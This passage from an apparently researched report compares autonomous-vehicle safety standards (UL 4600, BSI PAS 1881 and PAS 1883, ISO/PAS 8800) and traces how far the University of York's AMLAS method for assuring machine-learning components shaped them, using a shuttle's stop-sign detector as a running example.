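- Changes include updates to the vehicle and changes around it, such as new types of object on the road. A detector trained before electric scooters became common could get worse without anyone altering the model.

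Developers have to update the safety case to reflect these changes. Wagner and his Edge Case colleague Carmen Carlan write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) that UL 4600 emphasises analysing how changes to a system affect its safety case. If developers retrain the stop-sign detector to recognise signs with graffiti, they need to check that it hasn't become worse at recognising signs in fog. This was one of the gaps the TIGARS project had found.

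### Answering a prompt about training data with AMLAS

For the shuttle, the scope's wording about faulty data can be read as a prompt to ask whether inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data could make the stop-sign detector dangerous. An engineer who has completed the AMLAS data management stage already has much of the answer. Document L contains the data requirements, M their justification, Q the log of how engineers produced the data, and S the results of checking the data against the requirements.

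| Possible problem | What AMLAS provides | What the vehicle's safety case still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are wrong | Accuracy requirements (L) and results of label checks (S) | Evidence that faults in the labelling and data-processing tools won't go unnoticed |
| Conditions are missing | Completeness requirements (L), their justification (M) and a record of gaps (S) | An argument about conditions outside the ODD, such as unforecast snow |
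| Some signs or places dominate | Balance requirements (L) and the sources of the images (Q) | An argument that the vehicle's total risk is acceptable despite any remaining imbalance |
| Reports from the road are wrong | No data requirement for such reports | A way to check that vehicles and staff report missed signs reliably |

Documents L and M also help to exclude irrelevant data, which the words "inaccurate, incomplete or biased" don't clearly cover. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a relevance requirement, which is that camera positions in the data must represent the camera's position on the vehicle. This excludes aerial pictures, which could be perfectly labelled but would teach the detector to recognise signs from the wrong angle.

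The safety case needs more than these four documents, because even a perfect set of images wouldn't establish that the shuttle stops. The engineers also have to connect the detector to the brakes, the map and the plan for sudden snow. York's SACE covers much of this, so an engineer who used it with AMLAS would have fewer gaps than the table suggests, though SACE may not lead a team to consider what happens if the map supplier goes bankrupt.

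AMLAS and UL 4600 help engineers catch different mistakes. AMLAS provides the structure of an argument, so if document M is missing, an assessor can see which claim is unsupported. But its patterns contain only the claims that York's researchers thought of, and none of those claims is specifically about repeatedly missing the same sign. UL 4600 provides a list that an assessor can compare with any argument to find missing claims. The list doesn't specify how hundreds of answers combine into an argument that the vehicle is safe. The developer has to work that out, and AMLAS can help with the machine-learning components.

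### Checking the claims in service

UL 4600 also has developers use safety performance indicators to monitor the claims in the safety case. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators from evidence, which developers generally collect before an assessment to support a claim. An indicator detects situations in which the claim might be false. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, measure harm or something close to it. Leading indicators, such as sensor malfunctions and perception failures, can warn of trouble earlier, including during simulation and road tests.

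Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the detector misses at most one stop sign in 8,000. The map lists the signs, so the operator can count the mapped signs that the detector misses. If the claim is true and the shuttles pass 8,000 signs in a month, the operator should expect about one miss. Assuming that misses are independent, six or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 1,700, so engineers who saw that many would have a strong reason to doubt the claim.

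A month with no misses is much weaker evidence, because even a detector that missed signs at twice the claimed rate would have no misses in about one month in seven. The count also depends on the map. If workers remove a sign and nobody updates the map, the operator will record a miss even though the detector was right.

Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that confidence in the indicators is low at launch because there is too little data. Their framework follows *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), which proposes deciding when to release a vehicle by combining testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. This is more realistic than demanding proof from billions of miles of driving, but it exposes the public to some risk while the operator collects data. Wagner and Carlan warn developers against setting low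 initial standards in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs.

When an indicator raises an alert, the cause may lie in the training data. Edge Case's Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list training data, testing, procedures and operations among the things a developer may have to fix. If the shuttle missed a cluster of signs on one street, engineers could return to the AMLAS data stage to collect more pictures of signs behind trees. Indicators also partly solve the monitoring problem that Paterson and colleagues left open. But the idea doesn't appear to come from York. Wagner and Carlan note that safety performance indicators are also central to the US Federal Aviation Administration's approach to safety assurance.

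### Koopman's reasons for using prompts

Koopman told Mobility Engineering that UL 4600 is a list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". He compared it with a standard for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. That standard helps manufacturers avoid overlooking known hazards. An engineer designing their first self-driving car may never have thought about fresh tyre marks. If another company has already had trouble with them, a prompt in UL 4600 can alert the engineer to the problem without prescribing a solution.

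The industry also hadn't settled on a technology or a way of testing it. A rule requiring every car to have lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could become outdated or exclude a better design. Koopman described the alternative: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise says that UL 4600 explicitly doesn't prescribe the overall design process or safety methodology.

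He gives a similar answer to people who think it's too early for a standard. In the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, he writes that UL 4600 checks whether an explanation of safety is credible and doesn't require any specific design approach. UL can also revise it without waiting five years. He tells those who complain about its length that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters".

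Koopman writes that UL 4600 provides criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't tell developers what the case has to look like. A team could therefore use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), another notation or plain text. He doesn't give a separate reason for leaving the notation open, but his concern about locking developers into outdated approaches would apply here too.

This seems to conflict with his remark that developers don't have flexibility "in how you describe that it's safe" and have to follow the standard's rules if others are to believe the description. He was probably referring to what a safety case has to cover and how strong its argument has to be, not to its notation.

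### Weak arguments and in-house assessors

A long list may encourage developers to give every item a short answer. For the prompt about snow, a developer could write that snow is rare on the route and the shuttle will stop if necessary, without checking weather records or testing a stop on a slippery road. A safety case could then answer every prompt but have little evidence for some of the answers. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

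The first edition was vulnerable to this problem. In his 2021 answers, Koopman describes the independent assessor as "primarily doing an audit on the completeness and traceability of the safety case". Such an assessor could confirm that the argument about snow existed and cited a document, but might not question whether the document was any good. The developer's own team was responsible for the detailed technical assessment.

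The panel changed this in the second edition. Koopman (2022) explains in *The UL 4600 Guidebook* that an independent assessor now examines the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form. The assessor could therefore reject the argument about snow for lack of weather records. This answers the objection well if the assessor is competent and willing to refuse approval. But UL 4600 still has no pass mark, so one assessor might accept an injury every ten years while another would not.

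The assessor can also work for the developer. Koopman replies that "independent" doesn't have to mean "external". The development team first vets its own safety case, and then an organisation at arm's length from the team, inside or outside the company, examines it. He has encouraged developers to use an outside body for the second assessment, but UL 4600 doesn't require one. The approach behind the initial draft had included an external assessment process, partly for transparency.

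An in-house assessor may know the vehicle better than an outsider and find more mistakes, but depends on an employer that may want to launch on schedule. The public can't easily check the result, because UL 4600 doesn't require a company to publish its safety case and there is no special certificate. "The finish line is when the independent assessor signs off," Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "but the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

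These rules protect trade secrets and may make developers more willing to record unflattering evidence. But they give shuttle passengers much less reason for confidence, because passengers can't know how rigorously the assessor challenged the safety case.

### The evidence for a connection to York

The clearest connection between York and UL 4600 predates AMLAS. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* traces UL 4600's definition of a safety case to the UK's Defence Standard 00-056, whose lead author, according to the university, was York's John McDermid. McDermid may not have written the definition, but UL took a central idea from a document York had worked on. Bloomfield and colleagues found that most standards for whole systems required some form of safety case, so the idea was not unusual.

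York's notation, GSN, could have reached the drafters through Uber. York says Uber used GSN for its self-driving cars, and Uber published its safety case framework in July 2019, five months before UL's voting draft. Wagner and Carlan report that an Edge Case team had independently reviewed the framework. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety, was also among the first members of UL's panel and recalls telling UL that Uber had a lot to contribute. The drafters therefore very probably knew GSN, but they left the form of the safety case open rather than adopting it.

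The wording about data is a weaker clue. "Inaccurate", "incomplete" and "biased" are close to the opposites of accuracy, completeness and balance, three of York's four data properties. The fourth, relevance, has no obvious counterpart in UL's phrase. York's researchers had published the properties seven months before the voting draft, so the drafters could have seen them. But UL's words are ordinary ones for faulty data, and the drafters might have chosen them without York's influence.

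AMLAS came too late for the first edition, and the later ones show little sign of it. The voting committee was already starting to review the second edition in August 2021, six months after AMLAS appeared. Koopman lists seven task groups that drafted changes, none of them for machine learning. He says most of the changes clarified the standard or added helpful detail and didn't alter its general nature.

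The third edition followed in March 2023. Its main addition was coverage of self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), although Edge Case had earlier planned a separate truck standard. The published scope names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not AMLAS or GSN. This is only modest evidence that AMLAS had no effect, because a scope statement need not name every source that influenced a standard. UL had expected to update the standard about once a year, but the American National Standards Institute's shop still lists the 2023 edition as the most recent.

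The panel's membership is weak evidence of York's influence. UL says the panel included people from the United Kingdom and from universities, but they could have come from many institutions besides York. Even if York had a seat, that wouldn't show that AMLAS influenced the revision, which was mostly about other subjects.

A direct reference to AMLAS comes from people close to UL 4600, not from the standard itself. In their 2024 framework for building safety cases that comply with UL 4600, Wagner and Carlan use GSN and write that the AMLAS patterns "may be used to refine the claims". In 2022, Carlan had worked with Simon Burton and Lydia Gauerhof, who had both worked with York, on a paper about updating safety arguments for machine-learning components. So by 2024, Edge Case knew AMLAS and considered it compatible with its own approach. The framework appeared a year after the standard's third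 edition, so it can't show that AMLAS influenced any of the three editions.

Like York's work, UL 4600 requires a safety case, and it takes its definition of one from a source with a York connection. It leaves out the six AMLAS stages, which is consistent with its policy of not prescribing a development process. Nothing on record suggests that the panel considered AMLAS and rejected it. A developer can still use AMLAS for the stop-sign detector, because UL allows a safety case to combine different kinds of argument and different standards.

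## British Standards Institution specifications for automated vehicles

UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, whereas the British Standards Institution (BSI) began with trials, in which a trained person usually watches the vehicle and can take over. BSI's main safety specification, PAS 1881, mostly concerns how an organisation runs a trial, and its few requirements on machine learning leave the method to the developer. BSI doesn't list York among the organisations that drafted PAS 1881 or PAS 1883, its vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). PAS 1883's author came from the University of Warwick, and the document later informed an ISO standard.

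### Why BSI began with trials and vocabulary

In 2015 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, recommended that the government develop standards for self-driving vehicles with BSI and promote them abroad. BSI and the Transport Systems Catapult, a publicly backed technology centre, then looked for gaps in the existing standards. *Connected and autonomous vehicles* (Fleming, Peters and colleagues, 2017) found 661 relevant standards but very few specifically about automated vehicles.

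They gave two main reasons for working on tests and trials. They considered standards for testing and functional safety critical to public acceptance, which was one of the barriers they had found. Britain was also already running trials and could gain a first-mover advantage by turning that experience into standards. Machine learning wasn't among their seven priority areas.

The reason for a shared vocabulary was more practical. A city council buying a shuttle service and a manufacturer explaining what its vehicle can do might each describe an ODD. If they use different words, neither can easily tell whether the vehicle suits the city. Iain Forbes, head of the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, also linked the vocabulary to public confidence, according to Transport Network's *Common language published to help AV development*.

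Forbes's centre sponsored the programme, which produced these documents among others:

- PAS 1880 contains guidelines for developing and assessing a vehicle's control system. Spencer (2020), in *BSI unveils C/AV ‘safe test’ blueprint*, reported that BSI expected it to give companies more confidence in their vehicles' safety.
- PAS 1881 specifies the safety case for a trial.
- PAS 1882 specifies the data that organisations must keep for investigating incidents. As BSI's *Data collection and management for automated vehicle trials* (2021) explains, this includes data that the organisation holds but the vehicle doesn't use for driving.
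- PAS 1883 provides the vocabulary for ODDs.
- The BSI Flex documents come out in numbered versions, so BSI can update them quickly. BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles*, Flex 1886, is for vehicles whose operator is somewhere else, and BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles*, Flex 1887, is about the people who operate them. Flex 1890 defines general terms and reached its fifth version in BSI (2023).

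Fleming (2022), in *CAV Standards Update*, counted more than 4,000 downloads of the series and its vocabulary across 55 countries. Because the documents are free, the downloads are better evidence of interest than of use.

### PAS 1881 and the safety driver

In the 2020 edition, Fowler distinguishes system safety from operational safety. System safety includes the faults covered by ISO 26262, the functional insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448, and cybersecurity. Operational safety is about how the vehicle interacts with its route, its safety driver, its passengers and everyone nearby. PAS 1881 covers operational safety and relies on the results of separate system safety assessments. The safety case must include an overview of those assessments and identify who carried them out.

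The organisation responsible for the trial owns the safety case, and a competent, experienced person must write it or supervise the writing. The safety case must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the organisation has taken every measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

For the shuttle bus, the organisation would have to describe the ODD, assess the route and the risks to everyone affected, and draw up an emergency plan with the emergency services. It would also need a security assessment, test results, insurance details and a process for recording near misses. Any change that could affect safety, such as a software update, has to go into the safety case. A trial on public roads also needs an ethics committee's approval and a public version of the safety case, which Fowler allows to be a high-level summary. UL 4600 does not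 require a public version.

The organisation also needs evidence that the safety driver has enough time to recognise a problem and respond. Suppose the shuttle travels at 20 miles per hour and normally starts braking gently 20 metres before a stop line. If it doesn't brake there, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes twice as hard needs about 23 metres to stop, so the shuttle would end up about three metres past the line. The engineers could have the shuttle brake earlier, or have it alert the driver sooner when it hasn't detected a sign that is on the map.

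A case study in PAS 1881 deals with a similar problem. The team introduced faults on a controlled site and measured how far the vehicle moved sideways before the driver corrected it. On roads with less room than that, the driver would have to take control before reaching any hazard right beside the lane.

If the driver can't stop the shuttle in time, engineers using AMLAS can't count the driver as a backup for missed stop signs when they set the detector's requirements.

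### What PAS 1881 requires of machine learning

The 2020 edition sets binding requirements on machine learning in two parts of the safety case. The vehicle description must demonstrate that the system's decisions are reliable and safe and that "training data are representative of the ODD". The testing section must explain how the organisation assured the software, especially "model assurance, traceability of decision and validation/confidence of training data", and summarise the tests. A non-binding note suggests that those writing the safety case may want advice from machine-learning experts.

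| Requirement in PAS 1881 (2020) | Closest part of AMLAS | What PAS 1881 leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data represent the ODD | Data requirements for relevance and completeness, with results of checks | Which conditions need images, and how many |
| Decisions are reliable and safe | Scoping, model requirements and verification | What counts as reliable, for example per frame or per stop sign |
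| Traceability of decisions | Development log, which records the developers' choices | Whether this means the developers' choices or the model's individual answers |
| Overview of tests | Verification results from data hidden from the developers | Who runs the tests, and whether the developers have seen them before |

A developer could answer the requirement on training data with one paragraph about where the images came from, whereas AMLAS would require all the documents of the data management stage. An assessor who wanted more could ask for AMLAS, but PAS 1881 doesn't mention it or require Goal Structuring Notation.

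The difference in testing is clearest in a case study about autonomous pods. The team sorted its planned tests into four groups, according to whether the pod was going straight or turning and whether the hazard was still or moving. When the pod failed, engineers revised its software and sensors, then repeated the earlier tests, including those it had passed. This is a good way to find out whether a fix has broken something else, but for a trained model, repeating tests that the developers already know is no substitute for hidden verification data like those in AMLAS. Fowler also reports that the four groups covered every type of scenario the pod could be expected to meet, but the groups are so broad that a passenger in a dark coat at dusk counts only as a moving hazard.

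PAS 1881's requirement for representative data matches AMLAS but was published a year before it. York's 2019 survey of the machine-learning lifecycle was already available, but PAS 1881 doesn't list it or any other York work. It does list ISO/PAS 21448, which already advised checking training data for bias in routes and driving conditions, so ISO is the better-documented source of the requirement.

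### The 2022 and 2026 editions

In 2022 BSI added requirements for a safety management system (an organisation's standing arrangements for managing safety) to those for the safety case. BSI also explicitly included privately owned land and aligned the new edition with the newer specifications on incident data, ODDs, safety operators and cybersecurity. It dropped "trials and testing" from the title, although they remained the subject. BSI's summary of the edition doesn't mention machine learning.

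BSI published the third edition of PAS 1881 on 16 March 2026. It has 58 pages, compared with 32 in the first edition, but its scope is narrower. The 2020 edition covered remote operators, whereas the new one is limited to vehicles with a safety driver or operator on board who can intervene immediately. It also covers how to assure the override controls, so that an organisation can rely on the driver as a safety measure.

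ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025) lists the main changes as route assessments, modifications to the base vehicle, responses to incidents, and overrides, none of which is about machine learning. The Safety Critical Systems Club, which publishes the Goal Structuring Notation standard, shared BSI's invitation to comment on the draft. Engineers who knew York's work could therefore have suggested changes, but the invitation isn't evidence that any did.

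### Turning an ODD into data requirements

PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers fixed features such as roads and junctions, and the dynamic elements are traffic and the vehicle itself. An annex gives an example from the Capri project's trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, where the vehicle could use spaces it shared with pedestrians but not public roads.

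If the vehicle had a trained pedestrian detector, engineers using AMLAS could turn entries in that ODD into requirements like these:

| Entry in the Capri ODD | Robustness requirement for the model | Data requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rain up to 10 mm per hour | Meets its performance threshold at every rate up to 10 mm per hour | Images in light and moderate rain, and at the lower end of heavy rain |
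| Light and moderate snow | Meets the threshold when snow reduces visibility to 500 metres | Images with snow in the air and on the ground |
| Day, night and artificial light | Meets the threshold from above 2,000 lux to below 1 lux | Images in daylight, at dusk and at night, with and without lamps |
| Vulnerable road users | Meets the threshold for each kind of person | Images of cyclists and people on mobility scooters as well as pedestrians |

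The units make the requirements much easier to test than words like "heavy rain" would. But PAS 1883 also requires the writer of an ODD to specify the period over which rainfall is measured, and the Capri example doesn't include one. If 10 mm is the total for an hour and it all falls in ten minutes, the rate during those minutes is 60 mm per hour, which BSI would classify as "violent". A detector tested only at 10 mm per hour might fail at that rate.

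The example also comes as both a checklist and a text. The checklist allows only small depths of snow and standing water, but the text sets no limit on depth. A team that worked from the text alone might collect images of deep snow that the vehicle is not meant to drive through.

Neither version mentions fog. PAS 1883 recommends measuring fog by the distance at which only 5% of the light in a beam remains. If that distance is 100 metres, about 55% remains after 20 metres (0.05 to the power of 0.2). Engineers could use this measure to relate simulated fog to real fog, which was a problem in the AMLAS stop-sign example. BSI cautions that visibility measures apply directly only to sensors that use visible light, so a lidar would need separate analysis.

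The taxonomy classifies people by type, not clothing, so even a complete ODD wouldn't reveal the hazard of the dark woollen coat. Users can add attributes, but they would first have to find the problem, for example through the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448.

### From Warwick to ISO 34503

The technical author of PAS 1883 was Siddartha Khastgir of WMG, an engineering group at the University of Warwick. BSI published PAS 1883 on 31 August 2020, six months before AMLAS appeared, so it can't have drawn on AMLAS. Its further reading includes nothing from York, though it does include a 2018 description of road structures by Krzysztof Czarnecki, who had co-written the 2017 analysis of ISO 26262 at Waterloo.

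In July 2022 Fleming, BSI's head of transport and mobility, described PAS 1883 as the "basis" of ISO 34503, an international standard for specifying ODDs. ISO released the standard in August 2023, and in March 2025 BSI withdrew the original PAS 1883 and replaced it with a guide to using the ISO standard. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025) says more cautiously that the content of PAS 1883 "informed" ISO's work.

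Both descriptions come from BSI, which aimed to influence international standards and had an interest in reporting success. But BSI also removed the content that ISO 34503 had superseded, so the two documents must have overlapped considerably. This makes the influence much easier to trace than York's contribution to ISO 21448.

HVM Catapult's *Foundational ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* credits WMG with leading an ISO standard alongside partners in 12 countries. It doesn't give the standard's number, so it's only weak evidence of Warwick's role in ISO 34503.

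### TRL, Warwick and the absence of York

TRL, a British transport research company, probably had the most influence on PAS 1881. Its employee Camilla Fowler was the technical author, and the specification's emphasis on routes, drivers and emergency plans fits TRL's experience of running trials. The steering group had 16 member organisations, including Warwick's WMG, Loughborough University, Transport for London and the self-driving software companies FiveAI and Oxbotica. The PAS 1883 steering group had 17, including WMG, Loughborough, TRL and the Met Office.

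York is on neither list. BSI was clearly willing to work with universities, since Coventry University (2024) later supplied Flex 1887's technical authors. There is no published reason for York's absence, but one plausible explanation is that its research was mainly about system safety, which PAS 1881 leaves to other documents. York may still have had some indirect influence. The PAS 1881 group included the consultancy Adelard, which ran the TIGARS project with York's financial support, and HORIBA MIRA, whose chief engineer for functional safety wrote a letter supporting York's claims of influence. BSI also consulted a wider review panel for each document but did not name its members.

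Three organisations that helped to produce PAS 1881 also took part in an early assessment against it. According to BSI's *Driving standards for autonomous vehicles with Project Endeavour* (2021), BSI spent three days in February 2021 remotely assessing Oxbotica's safety case against the specification, using criteria that TRL had helped to develop. BSI had published PAS 1881, TRL employed its author, and Oxbotica was on its steering group. All three knew the rules well, but an outsider might have noticed sooner that the requirements on machine learning were vague.

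In BSI's roadmap (2022), industry experts list verification and validation of machine-learning models for safety cases as a priority for new standards. AMLAS had been available for more than a year by then. The experts may not have known about it, or they may have wanted a formal standard rather than guidance from one university. The roadmap also lists ISO/PAS 8800 as in development, and BSI later published a worked example for it.

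### Their place in UK rules

PAS 1881 supplements the Department for Transport's code of practice by specifying what a safety case should contain. It is not a law, and following it doesn't guarantee that a road authority or insurer will accept a safety case. TRL's *Safety Cases for Automated Vehicle Technology Trials* describes a safety case as a department requirement for trials on UK roads, but Fowler writes, more carefully, that the code recommends one.

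Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and ISHN reported in November 2025 that the new PAS 1881 would complement government regulations then in development. The 2026 edition doesn't apply to trials with nobody on board to take over. For remotely operated vehicles, BSI offers Flex 1886 and 1887, which contain guidance rather than requirements.

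## ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety argument for AI in vehicles

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and PAS 1881 leave developers to work out most of the safety argument for a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800 is mainly about that argument, so if York's method influenced any of the vehicle standards, the influence should be easiest to find there.

The drafters could have read AMLAS almost from the start. ISO (2021) presented the ISO/PAS 8800 project to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles in September 2021, seven months after AMLAS was published. According to ISO, voting on the final draft ran from 21 August to 16 October 2024.

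ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors caused by faults or functional insufficiencies (reproduced in Mickle and Nelson, *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, 2025). As in ISO 26262, only physical harm counts, so a voice assistant that insulted passengers would fall outside the definition.

### Its place among the other standards

Joyce and colleagues, of the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, group ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and treat it as the document for checking whether engineers can trust an AI system's decisions.

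Which documents apply depends on the product. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The controller doesn't sense its surroundings, so ISO 21448 doesn't apply, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar case, a model that estimates how much charge remains in a battery. All three documents would apply to the shuttle's stop-sign detector, but ISO/PAS 8800 would cover only the parts that are or contain a trained model. Hand-written code that resizes the camera's pictures would stay under the older standards.

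ISO leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so ISO/PAS 8800, like AMLAS, takes effect once someone has assigned safety requirements to the AI. It assumes that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its AI components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done so for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. This criticism applies equally to AMLAS. If the criticism is right, a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames may look precise but have no firm basis.

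When drafting of ISO/PAS 8800 began, guidance on AI and vehicle safety was already spread across different documents, and Simkin listed several overlapping ones in 2023. ISO used ISO/PAS 8800 to harmonise two of them: section D.2 of ISO 21448 and an annex to ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems then in preparation. That annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

The drafters also relied on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety in any industry. ISO adapted the report's material on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, redundant architectures, and confidence in development frameworks, so ISO/PAS 8800 has an acknowledged source other than York on those four subjects. The report also sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing standards can deal with it, but ISO didn't explicitly use these categories.

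### From cause to harm

In the introduction, ISO proposes a causal model of functional insufficiencies as the basis for deriving safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Mickle and Nelson list three kinds of root cause: problems with the data, the model's design, and the requirements.

Simon Burton, who led the ISO group, had published a model of this kind in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. For the passenger in the dark coat, his chain would look like this:

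- Cause: the training images include few people in long, dark coats.
- Insufficiency: the detector hasn't learned to recognise them.
- Triggering condition: a passenger in such a coat walks in front of the shuttle at dusk.
- Error: the detector reports a clear path.
- Failure: no later check catches the error, and the shuttle moves off.

Engineers can intervene at any point in the chain. More pictures of dark coats would address the cause, ending the service at sunset would avoid the trigger, and a second sensor might catch the error. Burton wants evidence of how well each measure works. For a second sensor, this includes its "diagnostic coverage", the share of dangerous errors it catches. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second sensor catches 90% of those misses, the shuttle misses one in 10,000. But engineers have to measure the 90% on people the detector missed, because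 the shuttle's ultrasonic sensors might detect 90% of all pedestrians and still miss everyone in thick wool.

Burton ended his 2022 paper by proposing that ISO/PAS 8800 refer to a causal model like his, and the published document includes one. This is one of the best-documented cases of an individual's research shaping the document. The model doesn't come from AMLAS, which is organised by stages of development and has no such model. Burton wrote the paper at Fraunhofer and took the model's basic sequence from a 2004 paper on dependable computing.

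### Deriving the requirements

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO's safety lifecycle as iterative, starting with the assurance argument and the safety requirements, followed by work on data and the model. AMLAS is also iterative.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates Clause 9's rules for requirements as part of a worked example. Developers first define the input space, which is the range of inputs the AI system must handle, and then refine the requirements they received from the vehicle's engineers. Each refined requirement must trace back either to something the vehicle needs or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. For example, a requirement to detect signs in fog could come from the operational design domain, and a requirement to have two people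 label every dusk picture could come from an analysis of labelling errors.

Developers also have to tell the vehicle's engineers if the AI system fails a requirement or meets it for only part of the input space. If the sign detector fails in thicker fog, the engineers can then exclude such fog from the vehicle's operating conditions or rely more on the map.

Under AMLAS, developers must set at least performance and robustness requirements for the model. Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists 12 properties, and Mickle and Nelson advise that developers may need requirements for each. Some of these, such as robustness and predictability, are properties of the model, while others, such as maintainability and explainability, are properties of the organisation or the development process. Clause 9 also has developers consider privacy laws that might limit what data they can collect in some regions, and defaced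 stop signs, although cybersecurity is outside the document's scope.

Mickle and Nelson use a pedestrian detector to show how a requirement can be refined. The original requirement is that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row stays below one in a million per hour. The input space may be too complex for developers to calculate that probability, so they replace it with a limit on double misses over a set amount of driving, and add a requirement to show that they have covered enough different types of pedestrian.

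Demonstrating the original target through driving alone would take about three million hours without a double miss. The diversity requirement prevents developers from collecting easy hours with only adults in daylight, but it doesn't make up for the missing hours.

The requirement in the pedestrian example limits consecutive misses, unlike the AMLAS requirement for stop signs. Burton wrote in the 2022 paper that requirements should specify how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate. The pedestrian example appears among extracts from Clause 9, which suggests that it comes from ISO's text. If it does, Burton is a more likely source for it than AMLAS.

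### Data sets as something that can fail

The 16-page Clause 11 sets out a separate lifecycle for data sets. Developers analyse a data set's safety, write its requirements, and then design, produce, verify, validate and maintain it. AMLAS covers the middle steps in much the same way.

ISO's data lifecycle begins with a safety analysis, which is its longest part. Mickle and Nelson explain that developers look for ways the data set could fall short, work out the causes and consequences, and choose countermeasures and metrics. For example, if labellers tend to overlook dark figures at dusk, developers could have a second person label every dusk picture and measure how often the two labellers disagree.

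AMLAS's accuracy requirement leads engineers to similar problems, but AMLAS doesn't include a separate safety analysis of the data. ISO's 2019 advice on errors in the training process is a closer precedent.

Developers also have to revise the data requirements if the vehicle or its surroundings change, or if they discover a new dangerous scenario. Each data requirement has to trace to an AI safety requirement and meet the general criteria for requirements in ISO 26262.

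### Testing, safety analysis and operation

Under Clause 12, developers test the AI component, integrate it into the AI system and test it again. They then evaluate its safety-related performance and carry out safety validation. The document also compares virtual and physical testing.

Clause 13 covers safety analysis, including analysis of test results. If the sign detector fails 40 tests, its developers need to check whether the failures share a cause before they add more training pictures. An annex gives an example of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. In the August 2024 draft, ISO divides the example into four steps: define the purpose, model who or what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions, and find scenarios that could lead to them. For the shuttle, an unsafe control action would be moving off with someone in front,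 and a false report of a clear path could lead to it.

Clause 14 covers vehicles in service. Developers plan how to collect data from these vehicles, judge the risk from any problems they find, and choose countermeasures. They may have to retrain the model, validate and approve it again, and install the new version. They also re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, even if nobody has reported a problem.

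### Numbers and judgement

Clause 8 requires each project to have its own assurance argument, and one of its subsections covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and his Fraunhofer colleague Herd explain why an argument needs both.

They start from a measured failure rate, in which every test picture usually counts equally. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of people in daylight and 2% at dusk. On a test set of 90% daylight and 10% dusk pictures, it misses 0.29% of people. If half the people the shuttle meets are out at dusk, it misses 1.05% of them, more than three times as many. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often the shuttle runs at dusk, but they can't correct for a factor they haven't recognised, such as dark coats.

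Burton and Herd describe the difference with a four-level scale of uncertainty. The first two levels are chance variation and statistical confidence, and more test pictures help with the second. The third is whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what to measure. A million pictures without a dark coat would give a very precise answer but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty at the last two levels. Engineers have to address those through argument, for example by explaining how they chose the test conditions and why they consider the list complete.

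AMLAS also combines test results with written justifications, but it has no comparable scale of uncertainty. ISO/PAS 8800 gives uncertainty more space, with another subsection on refining requirements "to manage uncertainty". Burton's research is a more likely source of this emphasis than AMLAS. Neither document sets a general pass mark.

### The AMLAS stages, clause by clause

All six AMLAS stages have some counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800, but ISO didn't adopt any of them unchanged.

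| AMLAS stage | Closest part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Verdict | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clause 6 (the wider system), Clause 8 (context of the argument), start of Clause 9 | Reframed | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are the main sources of the component's requirements |
| Requirements | Clause 9 | Reframed | Requirements may also come from causes of insufficiencies |
| Data management | Clause 11 | Reframed | Adds safety analysis and maintenance of data sets |
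| Model learning | Clause 10, and training principles in Clause 15 | Reframed | Gives more attention to architecture |
| Verification | Clause 12 | Match only | Adds safety validation of the AI system |
| Deployment | Clause 10 (target hardware), Clause 12 (integration), Clause 14 | Reframed | Spreads the work over three clauses and adds field data |

The "reframed" verdicts depend on Burton and Herd's article, which lists AMLAS as one of five sources for its assurance argument. That argument closely resembles parts of the ISO document. The connection is indirect, and for a reader who finds it too weak, all six stages count as matches. Verification is a match either way, because testing on separate data was already standard practice.

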